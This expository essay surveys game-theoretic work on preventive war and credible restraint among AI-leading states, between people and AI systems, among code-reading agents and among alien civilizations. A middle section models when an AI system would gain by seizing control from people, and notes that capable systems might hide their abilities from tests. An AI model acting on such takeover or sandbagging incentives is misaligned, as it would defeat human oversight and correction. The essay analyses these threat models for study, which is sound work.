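| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

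The last column comes from their signalling games. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader exploited its advantage. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by exploiting it, and a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained leader would therefore pay a sunk cost of at most 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then collect its 50. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the rival can't learn from the payment that the leader is restrained. The payment also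 doesn't change the leader's later choice, because the money is gone whatever the leader chooses. Instalment costs fail for the same reasons.

Tying hands, by contrast, gives even an aggressive leader reason to keep its promise, as long as it would lose at least 50 by breaking it. Both types make the promise, so the rival never learns which type it is facing, but it no longer needs to know. A refundable deposit of 50 has the same effect.

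A promise of this kind can separate the two types only in the unusual case where an aggressive leader would rather fight a preventive war than leave its advantage unused. The leader might think, for example, that an unused advantage would let its rival catch up and threaten it. The penalty for breaking the promise would then have to be at least 60.

### Shifting power and shifting aims

The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the temptation at the time the state could break it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A financial penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Reputation may also become a weaker deterrent. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

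The leader's aims can change too, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. In the example, the rival would lose 10 in a war and 100 if exploited, so it will attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 10 percent. Even a modest chance that aggressive people will replace restrained ones in office could therefore lead to an attack. Patell and Guest present this as a weakness of tying hands as well. Their calculation assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will break the promise, although they showed earlier that a large enough penalty would prevent this. The danger remains if those who later take office might want domination more than anyone had allowed for.

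Several of the measures they suggest would be possible soon. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and give Congress more say over the use of force. Regular diplomacy could give rivals fresh evidence of American aims as those aims changed. None of these measures would be enough alone, and their details matter. For example, a 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That requirement might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no troops and be over in a day.

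A deposit could be larger and harder to ignore. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This avoids a weakness of deposits with a repayment date, which is that an aggressive state could wait until it was repaid before attacking. The size of the deposit is still a problem, since it may be worth less to the country as the country grows richer. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant. A state strong enough to destroy a rival might also take its deposit back by force, though it would then have to attack two targets at once.

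### Removing the option

A state could make the attack impossible instead of having to find a large enough penalty for it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or that refuse to help with it even when their operators ask.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse to attack. Even if they could, a rival would have to believe that the systems it knew about had this restriction and that no secret ones existed. A single inspection would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. A system that refused to attack anyone might still invent a technology that people could use for attacks, or help to build a successor without the restriction. If every generation had to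 pass the restriction on, mistakes in it would be very hard to correct.

Restrictions on weapons might be easier. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. To reassure a rival, such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal and be impossible for either side to fool. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that switches off inside a rival's borders only has to detect its location, which is simpler than detecting an attack.

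Key assets, such as military data centres, could also be set to shut down automatically if their owner strikes first. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm that disabled a country's defences would do far more harm than one that restored sanctions. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today, and are not sure it should.

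### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

All of this assumes the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. A real government might doubt that AI can provide one, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Each doubt lowers the expected harm from waiting.

In the example above, a rival that is certain the advantage is coming will attack unless it is at least 90 percent sure that the leader will not exploit it. A rival that sees only a one-in-four chance of the advantage arriving needs to be only 60 percent sure to hold back. Modest measures that would not stop the first rival from attacking could therefore be enough to stop the second. If the rival expects to catch up, the leader's promise only has to last until it does.

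Some reassurances could weaken this helpful doubt. Patell and Guest note that stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes might lead a rival to think that new AI weapons are close. If the rival's estimate of that chance rose from one in four to one in two, it would need to be 80 percent sure of the leader's restraint, and the oversight might do more harm than good. Progress in AI could also weaken the doubt, so a promise that was enough at first might have to become stronger over time.

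### People and an AI system that is growing stronger

The weaker party could also be humanity. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's argument to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and whose power is roughly human-level. They would grow stronger with more computing power and data, sometimes suddenly, and might speed up their own improvement. People could not count on them to honour a bargain made while the systems were weaker. Some of what the two sides would bargain over is also a source of power. An AI system becomes weaker if it accepts an off switch, and people become weaker if they let it improve itself, so any compromise on these points changes the terms of the next one.

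Peace between people and AI systems might be easier if they were in a stag hunt, where each side would cooperate if it trusted the other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the conditions for this are missing. Even developers cannot see clearly what their systems value, and the systems have no reason to think that people are trying to promote their welfare. The systems also have no means of dealing with people who break an agreement, and people could not enforce cooperation once AI surpasses human abilities.

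Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI. Suppose that an AI system does not care about people at all. Let θ be the fraction of its output that it could still produce without them, γ the fraction it would lose in a conflict with them, and x the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. The AI system will agree to leave them more than that share only if

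**x < 1 − θ + γ.**

The right side is people's leverage, which comes from the AI system's need for them and the harm they could do to it. If AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of them, so x is 0.2. An AI system that could produce 70 percent of its output without people has reason to leave them that much. One that could produce 90 percent would have reason to only if it would lose more than 10 percent of its output in a conflict. Unless people's ability to do harm grows as fast as AI's output, γ shrinks towards zero. The condition shows only that a good bargain is possible. A system with enough bargaining power could still leave people with less.

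Mohseni then lets people halt AI development while they still can. Suppose people and an AI system each get 50 a year now. Further development would raise the total to 300, but the AI system would then be strong enough to leave people only 30. People therefore halt development and both sides stay at 50, although both would be better off if people got 100 and the AI system got 200. If the AI system could bind itself in advance to that split, people would let development continue. It would have to do so early, because a later agreement would reflect its greater bargaining power. The agreement would also have to remain enforceable against a system that might be able to outthink the enforcers.

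People could also let development continue if the AI system cared enough about them. In Mohseni's model, the system weighs its own goal against human welfare, giving human welfare a weight of α. When the system no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power, peace leaves people as well off as they were before AI only if α is at least κ/(κ + u), where κ is what the system gains from one more unit of resources and u is what people gain from one more unit at that level of welfare.

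If people need a fifth of resources, u is about 1.8 in Mohseni's model, and the required α is 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. These numbers depend on the units of measurement, but the required α approaches 1 if the value of resources to AI keeps growing without limit relative to their value to people. If human productivity grows as fast as κ, the required α levels off below 1. Even if an AI system has no need of people, Mohseni expects it to compete with them for land, energy and materials if its goals are open-ended. Some argue that such a system would leave people alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would lose nothing in that case.

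Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the AI system's decision to seize control. In each step, a system that cooperates earns 1, but people may shut it down for good with probability p. Taking over costs it C once and removes this risk. With a discount factor of δ, it gains by taking over if

**C < δ/(1−δ) − 1/(1−δ(1−p)).**

At δ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, the right side is about 49, so the system would give up about 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate the risk. Saklakov concludes that peace can last only if the system would lose more than it gained from a takeover, because otherwise people who understand its incentives will shut it down first.

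Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant being shut down, the system in this example would need at least a 51 percent chance of success even if the attempt had no other downside. The model also keeps the system's power fixed. A system whose chances were improving might do better to cooperate now and take over later, so people could learn little from its good behaviour in the meantime, just as they learn little from sunk costs that an aggressive state is willing to accept.

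The power to shut AI down gives people leverage in Mohseni's model, but in Saklakov's it gives the AI system a reason to fight. In the example, p is the chance that people shut down a system that cooperates. If p falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the largest loss the system would accept to take over drops from 49 to 8. People could therefore keep their leverage without provoking an attack if they could credibly promise to shut down only a system that misbehaved. A rule that halts any sufficiently capable system breaks that promise. Mohseni shows that such a rule can also lead capable systems, even those that care about people, to hide their abilities, so that tests no longer reveal what people most need to know about them.

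### Agents that can read each other's code

Software might be able to make promises that people and states cannot, because it can let a rival read the instructions it will follow. Suppose two agents face the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint pays each 3, mutual arming pays each 1, and arming alone pays 5. They will meet only once. Instead of choosing a move, each submits a program that can read the other's program and then choose. Both submit this one:

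*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, arm.*

Each program finds that the other's text matches its own, so both agents hold back and get 3. If one agent submits a different program, the other program arms, and the first agent can get no more than 1. Neither gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, known as a program equilibrium. Because each program reads the other before it acts, it can respond to cheating in the same round, whereas punishment in the ordinary one-round game would need a second round.

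Two programs that always arm are still in equilibrium. The program above is fragile because it would arm against one that behaved identically but named a variable differently. A better program could examine what its rival will do instead of comparing texts, but an agent can also use such reasoning for extortion. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), gives the example of an agent that demands everything if it can prove that the other agent's program would give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if refused.

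DiGiovanni also drops the usual assumption that both agents choose their programs at the same time. An agent might then rush to commit to a high demand before its rival commits to anything. The rival might refuse to look at what the agent has done, to show that the demand cannot influence it. Both could do this and end up with incompatible demands, so being able to make credible promises does not ensure that agents will make compatible ones.

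The arrangement depends on each agent running the code it has shown. If an agent can display the program above but secretly run one that always arms, its rival will hold back, and the cheater will get 5. Both agents know this, so both cheat, and the displayed code is no longer evidence of what either will do. Suppose a false display has a chance v of being exposed before the programs act. A cheater then gets 1 if exposed and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 4v. An honest agent gets 3, so restraint requires v to be at least one half. If an agent got 12 for arming alone, v would have to be at least 82 percent. In the repeated game, 11 percent was enough when arming alone yielded 5, because a cheater also stood to lose in later rounds.

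A false display by a modern AI system would be difficult to expose because the system's behaviour comes mostly from weights learned in training, which people cannot read like ordinary instructions. DiGiovanni suggests that better tools for interpreting AI systems could eventually make some of their commitments verifiable. A rival would still need to know that the system it examined was the one making the decision and that no outside program could overrule it. If the system was growing stronger, the rival would also need to know that the system's successor would keep the same promise.

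## Civilizations that cannot talk or know who else exists

An agent that cannot check a rival's code still knows that the rival exists and can usually send it a message. Civilizations in different star systems might neither know of each other nor be able to communicate. This case is hypothetical, since nobody has found evidence of a civilization beyond Earth, but it shows what happens to restraint when agents can neither make promises nor check them.

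The best-known answer comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who move silently and shoot anyone they find.

### The case for striking first

Liu's argument starts from claims about what civilizations want and what they can know:

- Every civilization wants above all to survive.
- Civilizations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so any two of them may end up as competitors.
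- No civilization can be sure what another intends, or what the other believes about its own intentions. This is the "chain of suspicion".
- A backward civilization may advance very quickly, in a "technological explosion", so its present weakness is no guarantee of safety.

The conclusion also requires that one civilization can destroy another from a distance, using few resources and without revealing itself. If all this is true, a civilization should destroy any other it detects and hide so that no one does the same to it. That would explain why astronomers have heard nothing from other civilizations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. An empty galaxy would also explain it, and there are more than 75 other proposed explanations.

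States on Earth already face milder versions of both dangers. The chain of suspicion resembles the fear that builds between two leaders who doubt each other's motives, and the technological explosion gives a strong civilization the same reason to attack that a declining state has.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, presents the argument as a game. An alien civilization that has detected Earth can strike or do nothing. If it does nothing, Earth can strike or do nothing. Peace is worth 0 to both, and destroying the other side brings a small gain because it removes a possible future threat. Earth would therefore strike if it had the chance, so the aliens strike first. But this result is built into the payoffs. A strike always succeeds and has no downside for the attacker, so, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the aliens would gain by striking even if they were certain that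 Earth was peaceful.

Fear matters more in *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018). The paper argues that two civilizations could not learn to understand each other by exchanging signals. It adopts a theory of language in which words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. A person learning an unknown language on Earth can point at something, try a word and watch the reaction. With a speaker 200 light years away, each attempt would take 400 years.

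Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis then take a two-player game of the Cold War, in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and apply it informally to first contact. In a stag hunt, war is risk-dominant if striking is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to strike or hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 100 to each civilization. One that strikes a peaceful neighbour gets 95, two that strike each other get 50 each, and one that holds back while the other strikes gets nothing. A civilization should then hold back only if it is at least 91 percent sure that the other will too, and neither can say anything that would make the other that sure.

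Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous. They do not go as far as recommending a first strike, writing that such a conclusion "might be premature" (quoted in Dam, *First Attack, Final Offensive*, 2026). Steven Firth is more hopeful about contact. He holds that communication is possible and that first contact is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, according to Universe Today's *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (2023).

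### Retaliation and witnesses

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses lessons from nuclear strategy to dispute the claim that a strike would be safe, which is the easiest part of the argument to attack. In 1954 an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it could build a large thermonuclear force. The group's reasoning was much like Liu's, and fear of retaliation was a major reason the United States never acted on the plan.

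Korhonen argues that a civilization that could never harm the attacker is not worth attacking, and that a civilization capable of harm may retaliate. Retaliation would not take much, because a one-tonne spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light carries about half as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons.

The natural reply is to strike while the other civilization is still harmless, but distance makes this difficult. If the galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average. An attacker would see its target as it had been 200 years earlier, and its weapon would need at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilizations, the total delay would be almost 900 years. The target might by then have defences, or settlements around other stars. A few survivors could also rebuild. At a growth rate of 1 percent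 a year, 5,000 people would become 7 billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would take growth of 2 percent.)

Korhonen sums up the attacker's problem in one equation:

P(punished) = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄).

The four probabilities are that the attacker identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no other civilization able and willing to act against it. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, it still has an 18.5 percent chance of punishment. At 90 percent, the chance is 34 percent.

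Korhonen thinks a nearly one-in-five chance of punishment should make an attacker cautious, because nuclear powers seem to be deterred by the prospect of losing between 1 and 10 percent of what they have. But those powers did not believe that holding back would probably destroy them. If punishment would be as deadly as the attack a civilization fears, the civilization gains by striking when it thinks the chance of that attack is above 18.5 percent. A civilization that fully accepted Liu's premises would put the chance higher than that and strike despite the risk of punishment.

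Witnesses could make an attack much riskier. A civilization that notices an unprovoked attack learns that the attacker is dangerous, and may act before it becomes the next target. If the attacker is only 70 percent sure that there are no such witnesses, and still 95 percent sure of everything else, its chance of punishment rises from 18.5 to 40 percent. An attacker cannot easily avoid both a prepared victim and witnesses, because the victim has centuries to prepare if civilizations are far apart, and many others may be watching if they are close together. Korhonen adds that a civilization that looks weak may be a decoy set up by a stronger one to find out who attacks.

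### Evidence that others hold back

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that discovering one nearby civilization should be reassuring, because it would suggest that many more exist unseen. Since none has attacked Earth, something may be preventing attacks. If two civilizations both reasoned this way, each would expect the other to hold back, and they would avoid the trap.

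Jebari and Asker do not say what the mechanism is. The strength of their evidence depends on how long others have been able to detect Earth. Suppose that a peaceful galaxy and a hostile one seem equally likely at first, and that Earth would have had a 20 percent chance of surviving until now in a hostile one. Its survival then lowers the chance that the galaxy is hostile from 50 to 17 percent. But if other civilizations can detect only radio signals, which people have been sending for little more than a century, none beyond about 50 light years has had time to receive them and strike Earth. Earth would almost certainly have survived this long in either kind of galaxy, so its survival is very weak evidence that the galaxy is peaceful. The evidence is stronger if distant observers can recognize a planet with life on it, because Earth has had life for billions of years.

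### Doubt about a known rival

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulate a strong civilization and a weak one that may overtake it. Each can attack, hide or do nothing. A civilization loses 1 if it is destroyed. A selfish civilization loses nothing by attacking, while one with some moral reluctance loses 0.1. The table shows what each did when it reasoned about the other's beliefs. The ranges cover different beliefs about whether the weak civilization would overtake the strong one.

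| Aims, and what each side believes about them | How often the strong one attacked | How often the weak one hid |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish, and both know it | 100% | 17–66% |
| Both reluctant, and both know it | 0% | 0–8% |
| Both reluctant, but each thinks the other is 50% likely to be selfish | 0–23% | 31–50% |

The civilizations have the same aims in the last two rows, so the attacks in the last row are due only to doubt about the rival's aims. A strong civilization that knows its rival is reluctant can expect to be safe even after the rival overtakes it, because the rival would gain nothing by attacking. If the rival might be selfish, being overtaken is dangerous. Attacks occurred only when the strong civilization thought it was more likely than not to be overtaken. The rates are very uncertain, with error margins of almost 25 percentage points for attacks.

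Retaliation cannot deter anyone in this simulation. Each civilization knows where the other is, attacks arrive instantly, and an attack on a weaker civilization within range always destroys it. There are only two civilizations, so no third one can respond.

### An open list of players

Dam examined 16 treatments of the decision to strike first, some about civilizations and some about states, and found that ten assume a known set of players. The selection was not systematic, so the count is weak evidence about the wider literature. Dam argues that no civilization could know this set, because there may always be another nearby that it has not detected. Dam calls the roster of players "open" when no agent can be sure that its own list is complete.

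In Dam's model, a civilization V has located another, U, and can strike U in every step until U is gone, collaborate with U, or do neither. V wants only to survive for as long as possible, so it compares the number of steps it can expect to begin under each option. The model has a first step and then n later ones. If nobody attacks or helps V, it survives each step with probability a. Unseen agents may attack V, help V or strike U, and what they do may depend on V's choice.

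If no unseen agent acts, what V knows about U determines which course is better and by how many steps, m. Now suppose that unseen agents may act. V begins the first step for certain and the next with probability a, and nobody can change that in time. In the worst case for the better course, an unseen agent destroys V immediately afterwards if V takes that course, but protects V through every later step if V takes the other. The better course then falls behind by almost a(n−1) steps.

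If w is the probability that an unseen agent acts, the better course is still ahead when its expected gain, (1−w)m, is at least as large as its greatest possible loss, w·a(n−1). Solving for w gives

**w ≤ m / (m + a(n−1)).**

If w is at or below this threshold, the course that is better without unseen agents remains better on average, whatever else V believes about them. If w is above it, V could hold beliefs about them that make the other course better on average.

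In Dam's main example, U is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step, with a 99 percent chance of destroying V each time. V's own strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying U, and a is 0.9. With two later steps, V has a 73 percent chance of beginning the last one if it strikes and less than a 1 percent chance if it does neither. V can expect to begin 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither, so m is 0.722. Unseen agents could take away at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 steps, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445.

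| Later steps | Steps V can expect if it strikes | Steps if it does neither | Threshold | Threshold if no unseen agent would help V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.91 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 1.91 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 9.20 | 1.91 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

V has one of the strongest possible cases for striking first, because it knows that U is trying to destroy it. Yet a 4 percent chance that someone unseen will act over two hundred later steps is enough to make doing neither the better choice under some belief.

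The threshold is below one half for every course, because m is always smaller than a(n−1). Advice to collaborate has the same weakness. If U would return V's collaboration and so protect V from all other dangers, then when nobody else is there, collaborating is far better than doing neither. Even then, the threshold over sixty later steps is only 0.459.

### What the threshold leaves open

None of this proves that holding back is safer. A probability above the threshold means that some belief favours another course, but V may have no reason to hold that belief. For example, if V is certain that an unseen enemy will attack it whatever it does, the probability that an unseen agent acts is 100 percent, far above the threshold. Striking the known aggressor is still better than doing neither, because it removes one of the two dangers. The result could reverse only if unseen agents responded differently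 to V's different choices or dealt with U themselves.

Unseen agents can make it better to strike a harmless neighbour. In another of Dam's examples, U never attacks V, but a strong hostile agent has already found V and will attack it if V does nothing. Striking U would reveal V to a second hostile agent, which is weak but would attack sooner. The strong agent can attack only once, so it would choose another target rather than risk attacking V after V is already gone. On average, V begins 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes U and 1.97 if it does nothing.

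The very low threshold over two hundred steps also depends on an unseen agent being willing to protect V. Ordinary dangers limit what V can gain by striking to about 7.3 steps, however long the future is. An unseen agent that could keep V almost perfectly safe would be worth up to 179 steps. If no unseen agent would help, the threshold barely changes with the number of steps (last column of the table). Dam does not model why an unseen agent would protect V, and a reader who finds such protection implausible has reason to give more weight to that column. Even without that protection, V has no case for striking if there is an even chance that an unseen agent will act.

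Dam also asks what V could know, rather than what it should expect. Over two or more later steps, V can never know that the course it favours is at least as good as another, however much it has learned about U, unless it has observed that the other course would itself destroy V.

### Two kinds of doubt

In a two-player game, doubt about U makes a first strike more attractive, because leaving U alone is the main risk and no one else can respond to the strike. Doubt about third parties makes striking risky too. In Korhonen's equation, a civilization that is less sure it is unobserved must suspect its neighbour more strongly before it gains by striking. Dam's result is more general and less reassuring, because it allows for third parties that would punish a strike, others that would punish collaboration, and others whose attacks a strike might happen to prevent. Doubt about third parties can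 therefore weaken the reasons to attack without giving a civilization a reason to choose peace.

How far it does so depends partly on distance. Dam's thresholds assume that an unseen agent could be close enough to respond in the next step, since V can never rule this out. If V could rule it out, the case for striking the known aggressor would be stronger. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no reply can arrive before the third, and to 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. Delay thus protects an attacker from witnesses, although in Korhonen's argument it also gives the victim time to grow.

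Fast weapons give their targets less warning, but they don't remove the delay in gathering intelligence. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel travelling so close to the speed of light that its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. According to the paper, threats that emerge this suddenly give civilizations a strong motive to hide or to attack first. A victim with no warning cannot defend itself, but survivors elsewhere or witnesses could still retaliate.

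The results depend as much on what civilizations want. Dam's V cares only about its own survival, so it has no objection to destroying a harmless neighbour. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, a moral penalty only a tenth as large as the loss from being destroyed was enough to stop all attacks when both sides knew about the penalty. Korhonen's attackers weigh risks against benefits, but Korhonen acknowledges that a civilization might instead see exterminating others as a sacred duty and attack despite the risk of retaliation.
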